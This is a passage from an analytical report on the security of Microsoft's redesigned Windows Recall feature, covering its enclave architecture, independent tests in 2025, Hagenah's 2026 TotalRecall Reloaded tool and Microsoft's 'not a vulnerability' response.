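The redesigned Recall stays off until the user turns it on, and the user can remove it from Windows. Microsoft described the new design on 27 September 2024 and began releasing it to all owners of Copilot+ PCs in April 2025.

### The redesigned architecture

In May 2024, Windows decrypted the Recall database for any program that the owner started. The new version keeps the database and snapshots encrypted even while the owner is using the PC, and only code inside a virtualization-based security (VBS) enclave can decrypt them. A hypervisor, software that runs underneath Windows, closes off part of the PC's memory so that neither an administrator nor the kernel, the core of Windows, can read it. The PC's security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, protects the encryption keys, and Recall ties them to one user's Windows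 Hello identity.

To search, the user opens Recall and signs in again with Windows Hello. The enclave runs the search on an encrypted index, decrypts the matching snapshots and returns them to a background program called the Snapshot Service, which Windows shields from other programs with the same technology that protects antivirus software. The results then go to the program that draws the Recall window. After a time the authorisation expires and the user has to sign in again. Recall also limits how quickly a program can send it requests.

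In principle, this addresses the main flaws that Beaumont and Cunningham found in 2024. Malware that only copies the database gets encrypted data. So does an administrator who opens another person's folder, because the keys are tied to that person's sign-in.

Microsoft had also changed its account of the threat. In May 2024 it told reporters that an attacker needed physical access to the PC. In September it wrote that the enclave protects Recall from "malware or attackers operating on the machine", and that the time limit "restricts attempts by latent malware" to use a user's sign-in to steal data. Microsoft now treated malware already on the PC as a threat that the design should limit.

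"Restricts" is weaker than "prevents", and most of the post is similarly careful. Microsoft wrote that it aimed to "reduce the potential for exfiltration" and to "limit the impact of malicious queries", but it did not estimate how much harder theft would become. It claimed security "against even the most sophisticated attacks" only in the closing. Microsoft also disclosed that the program that draws the Recall window, which is the subject of the 2026 dispute, runs outside the enclave. It classed this program as "untrusted", meaning that the rest of the system should not rely on it to behave.

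Microsoft's security team spent months reviewing the design and trying to break in, and an outside company ran a separate test. In its post, Microsoft did not name the company or include its findings.

### Beaumont's review and other tests in 2025

On 21 April 2025, Beaumont wrote on Mastodon that the new version of Recall was "much better from a security and privacy point of view". But his partner had needed only five minutes to get into his Recall history and read his old Signal conversations, by guessing his Windows Hello PIN. Users must enrol a face or fingerprint before they can search Recall, but after setup it also accepts a PIN, so that a broken sensor doesn't lock them out. The redesign therefore did little to protect the people Galperin had in mind in 2024, whose partners may know the PIN or be able to guess it.

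He also found that Recall still took pictures of his payment card details, according to Ars Technica. Microsoft had added a filter for passwords, national identity numbers and card numbers, though it claimed only that the filter "helps reduce" how many of them Recall stores. Around the same time, Beaumont complained that he had seen no independent analysis of Recall from the security industry.

Four days after his review, Microsoft announced Recall's general release. The University of Pennsylvania's information security office had already warned on 14 April of "substantial and unacceptable" security, legal and privacy problems and urged its administrators to disable Recall, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft’s Windows Recall still raises security* (2026).

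In August 2025 The Register tested the filter on a Copilot+ laptop. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reports that Recall left out the card details typed into Microsoft's own shop and a bank's account numbers, but saved the same bank's balance and deposit pages. Beaumont drew attention to the fact that The Register had also opened Recall through the remote-control program TeamViewer with only a PIN. This matters more than the filter for the argument about malware, because someone who has learned the PIN and controls the screen can enter it from another continent, while a fingerprint reader needs a finger on the PC.

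Some other software makers added their own protections rather than wait for Microsoft to improve the filter. Signal released an update that stops Recall from capturing its conversations, and Beaumont tested the update and found that it worked. The Brave browser began blocking Recall by default. But Beaumont found that Recall recorded sessions in Citrix, which many companies use to give staff a remote desktop, even when Citrix's defence against screen capture was switched on. At one point, Recall also kept recording on his PC after the taskbar icon that shows when it is running had disappeared, and the icon did not return until he restarted the machine. Bowden had counted that icon among the reassurances in 2024.

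### TotalRecall Reloaded

Hagenah is an executive director in Zürich at SIX Group, which runs stock-exchange infrastructure. His first tool had copied the unencrypted database in 2024, and on 6 March 2026 he reported a new problem in the redesigned version to Microsoft. He sent the company his source code and instructions for reproducing the result. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that Microsoft opened a case nine days later and closed it on 3 April. Hagenah then published the tool as TotalRecall Reloaded.

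Hagenah found a weakness in AIXHost.exe, the program that displays Recall's results. Forshaw's method borrowed the identity of the same process in 2024. Once the user has signed in to Recall, the enclave's decrypted results reach this program, which runs with the user's ordinary rights and lacks the protections around the rest of Recall. Other software running as the same user can therefore get at the data there without administrator rights. Hagenah did not break the encryption or the enclave, which he called "rock solid".

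The tool still depends on the user's sign-in. Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) explains that it can wait until the user next opens Recall, or bring up a genuine Windows Hello prompt and wait for the user to respond. It can then take more than the user was looking for. According to an Ars Technica report reproduced in Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database*, it can collect both old and new records and continue after the user has closed Recall. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2024 statement that the only information to leave the enclave is what the user requests while actively using Recall, because malware could make the requests in the user's place.

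Without a Windows Hello sign-in, the tool could fetch the most recent screenshot, read some information about the database and delete the user's whole Recall history. Fetching the screenshot contradicts Microsoft's statement that snapshots are available only after a Windows Hello sign-in, but it does little harm, since malware can take its own screenshots. Deleting the history could matter more, because investigators would lose that record after a break-in. Hagenah also told Microsoft about other flaws that he is keeping private until the company has fixed them, according to GeekWire.

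For a criminal who infects PCs in bulk, the redesigned Recall is a less convenient target than the 2024 version. An infostealer that grabs what it can and leaves would get nothing useful from the encrypted files. It would have to wait on the PC unnoticed or risk an unexpected prompt, and nobody has published figures on how many users would approve one. Malware that only waits might steal the whole record within a day from someone who searches Recall daily, but might never get it from someone who turned Recall on and forgot about it. Hagenah similarly told CSO Online that the opt-in and the limited range of PCs reduce the exposure, and that the realistic uses were targeted abuse, surveillance and the pursuit of especially valuable victims. CSO Online's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026) adds that he released the code so that security software makers could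 learn to detect the technique before criminals adopted it.

### "Not a vulnerability"

Microsoft told Hagenah that what he had found "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". In its public statement, the company thanked him for reporting it responsibly but said the access was consistent with existing controls and was not "a bypass of a security boundary or unauthorized access to data". The BL:UF attributes this response to David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president for security. Microsoft also said in the statement that the authorisation period has a timeout, which, together with limits on repeated requests, reduces the impact of malicious queries.

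Hagenah responded to the point about the timeout by saying that his tool "silently holds the door open behind you" and then extracts everything Recall has captured. He called this "precisely the scenario Microsoft’s architecture is supposed to restrict". Microsoft did not deny in its statement that the tool works as he describes. A time limit is useful against malware only if it ends the malware's access, and Hagenah says this one does not.

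The decision is consistent with the rule Microsoft applies to programs run by the same user. Windows intentionally lets such programs interact, and antivirus software depends on this, as Tech Brew reports. The tool gained no rights the user lacked, and the data belonged to the user. A reader quoted by Slashdot conceded that Microsoft had a point, but contrasted Windows with Android, where one app generally can't read another's data.

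Thurrott, who had dismissed the critics in 2024, agreed with the company more warmly. In *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim*, he wrote that Microsoft "correctly disagrees" with Hagenah and that Recall works exactly as Microsoft has always described it. On his reading, Hagenah had shown only that a signed-in Windows user can run an app that reads that user's data. This leaves out the second sign-in, to Recall itself, which Thurrott mentions further down and which is the main thing the redesign added. He also wrote that Hagenah had "fraudulently claimed" in 2024 that Recall was a security nightmare. The accusation is unfair, because the database was readable then and Microsoft rebuilt the feature in response. Thurrott is more convincing when he says that people who worry about Recall can leave it off.

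The Verge's assessment fell between the two. It pointed out that malware of this kind could take screenshots anyway, but that Recall holds more.

Microsoft's weakest argument is that the result follows from the design, because Microsoft chose the design. It had already placed the Snapshot Service in a protected process and could have given the display program similar protection. Hagenah proposed this as a "fairly straightforward" short-term fix that would stop the technique he demonstrated. He told CSO Online that a lasting fix would require Microsoft to draw the Recall window inside a protected process or find another way to display snapshots without letting the raw data out. Malware could presumably still take screenshots of any snapshots the user opened, but it would no longer get the rest of the archive.

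Microsoft could reasonably decline to call the finding a vulnerability under its own criteria. But that decision does not establish that the time limit restricts latent malware in a way that matters to a victim. Hagenah tested that claim directly, and his published evidence goes against it.

### Beaumont's test of March 2026

Beaumont had meanwhile looked at Recall again. On 11 March, five days after Hagenah's private report and weeks before the tool was public, he wrote on Mastodon, "Yep, you can just read the database as a user process." He added that the database contained undisclosed fields for tracking the user's activity. He also said that neither antivirus software nor endpoint detection and response (EDR), the monitoring software that companies run on staff PCs, had raised an alert.

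Taken literally, the first sentence goes further than Hagenah, who found that the enclave decrypts nothing without Windows Hello. CSO Online, which quotes the posts, reports that Beaumont tested the current version separately, but not how or whether he had signed in to Recall first. If he had signed in, his result is much the same as Hagenah's. Otherwise, he may have read only information about the database that Hagenah could also reach without a sign-in, which would fit Beaumont's remark about tracking fields. He may also have found a more serious hole, but a single sentence on Mastodon is not enough to establish that.

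The BL:UF therefore overstates when it says that Beaumont "independently confirmed" Hagenah's technique. He reached a similar conclusion about what a user's own programs can read. His report that there were no alerts adds useful information but, as with his 2024 Defender test, he did not give the security products' settings in the posts that CSO Online quotes.

### Recall by December 2026

Microsoft had no plan to fix the problem when Windows Central covered it in April in *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not*. A news search with results up to mid-November 2026 found no report of a later fix. When The BL:UF reviewed the affair on 25 September, it mentioned no fix and still relied on Beaumont's posts from March. No later remarks by him on the dispute turned up.

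The future of Recall was uncertain for other reasons too. Bowden had reported on 30 January 2026 that Microsoft was rethinking the feature. Windows Central linked the review to users' anger over security, but in *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, Huculak (2026) cites sources who said that Recall had failed to deliver the experience Microsoft intended. He reported that the company wanted to develop the idea further, perhaps under another name. Microsoft is also phasing out the Copilot+ brand, under which it launched Recall. It did not use the brand to market its latest Surface computers, according to Giret (2026), in *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand*.

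In October 2026, Windows Latest discovered that Microsoft was testing an app called Context Vault, code-named Project Pantheon. It lets people save web pages, files and screenshots and search them later with AI. It takes no automatic pictures of the screen, so a thief would find only what the user had chosen to save. Microsoft has reportedly considered adding encryption, Windows Hello and separate access controls for each app. The per-app controls bear directly on the argument over Recall because they would separate one user's programs from each other. Microsoft has not confirmed any of this for a public release, and the test version also includes a connection that could let outside AI tools read the saved material. Huculak found no evidence that the app will replace Recall. On 23 October, TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall or this* described Recall as still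 built into Windows 11.

Evidence that criminals have stolen Recall data in real attacks is thin. GeekWire stated in April 2026 that malicious hackers had already written code to copy the screenshots and send them to a remote server. It named no malware, victim or date, and cited an article by Beaumont for the method. The same piece dates Hagenah's first tool to April 2025, ten months too late, so its unsupported claim about criminals deserves caution. The entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Recall Feature Still Exposes Sensitive User Data Despite Security Overhaul* (2026), summarises Hagenah's demonstration, not a theft. CSO Online and iTnews do not report a victim either.

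A lack of known victims is weak evidence that the redesign works. According to GeekWire, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall in April 2026, and only some of their owners will have turned it on. Infostealer makers therefore have little reason to write code for it. If an infostealer did target Recall, its victims might never learn that it had stolen their snapshots as well as their passwords.
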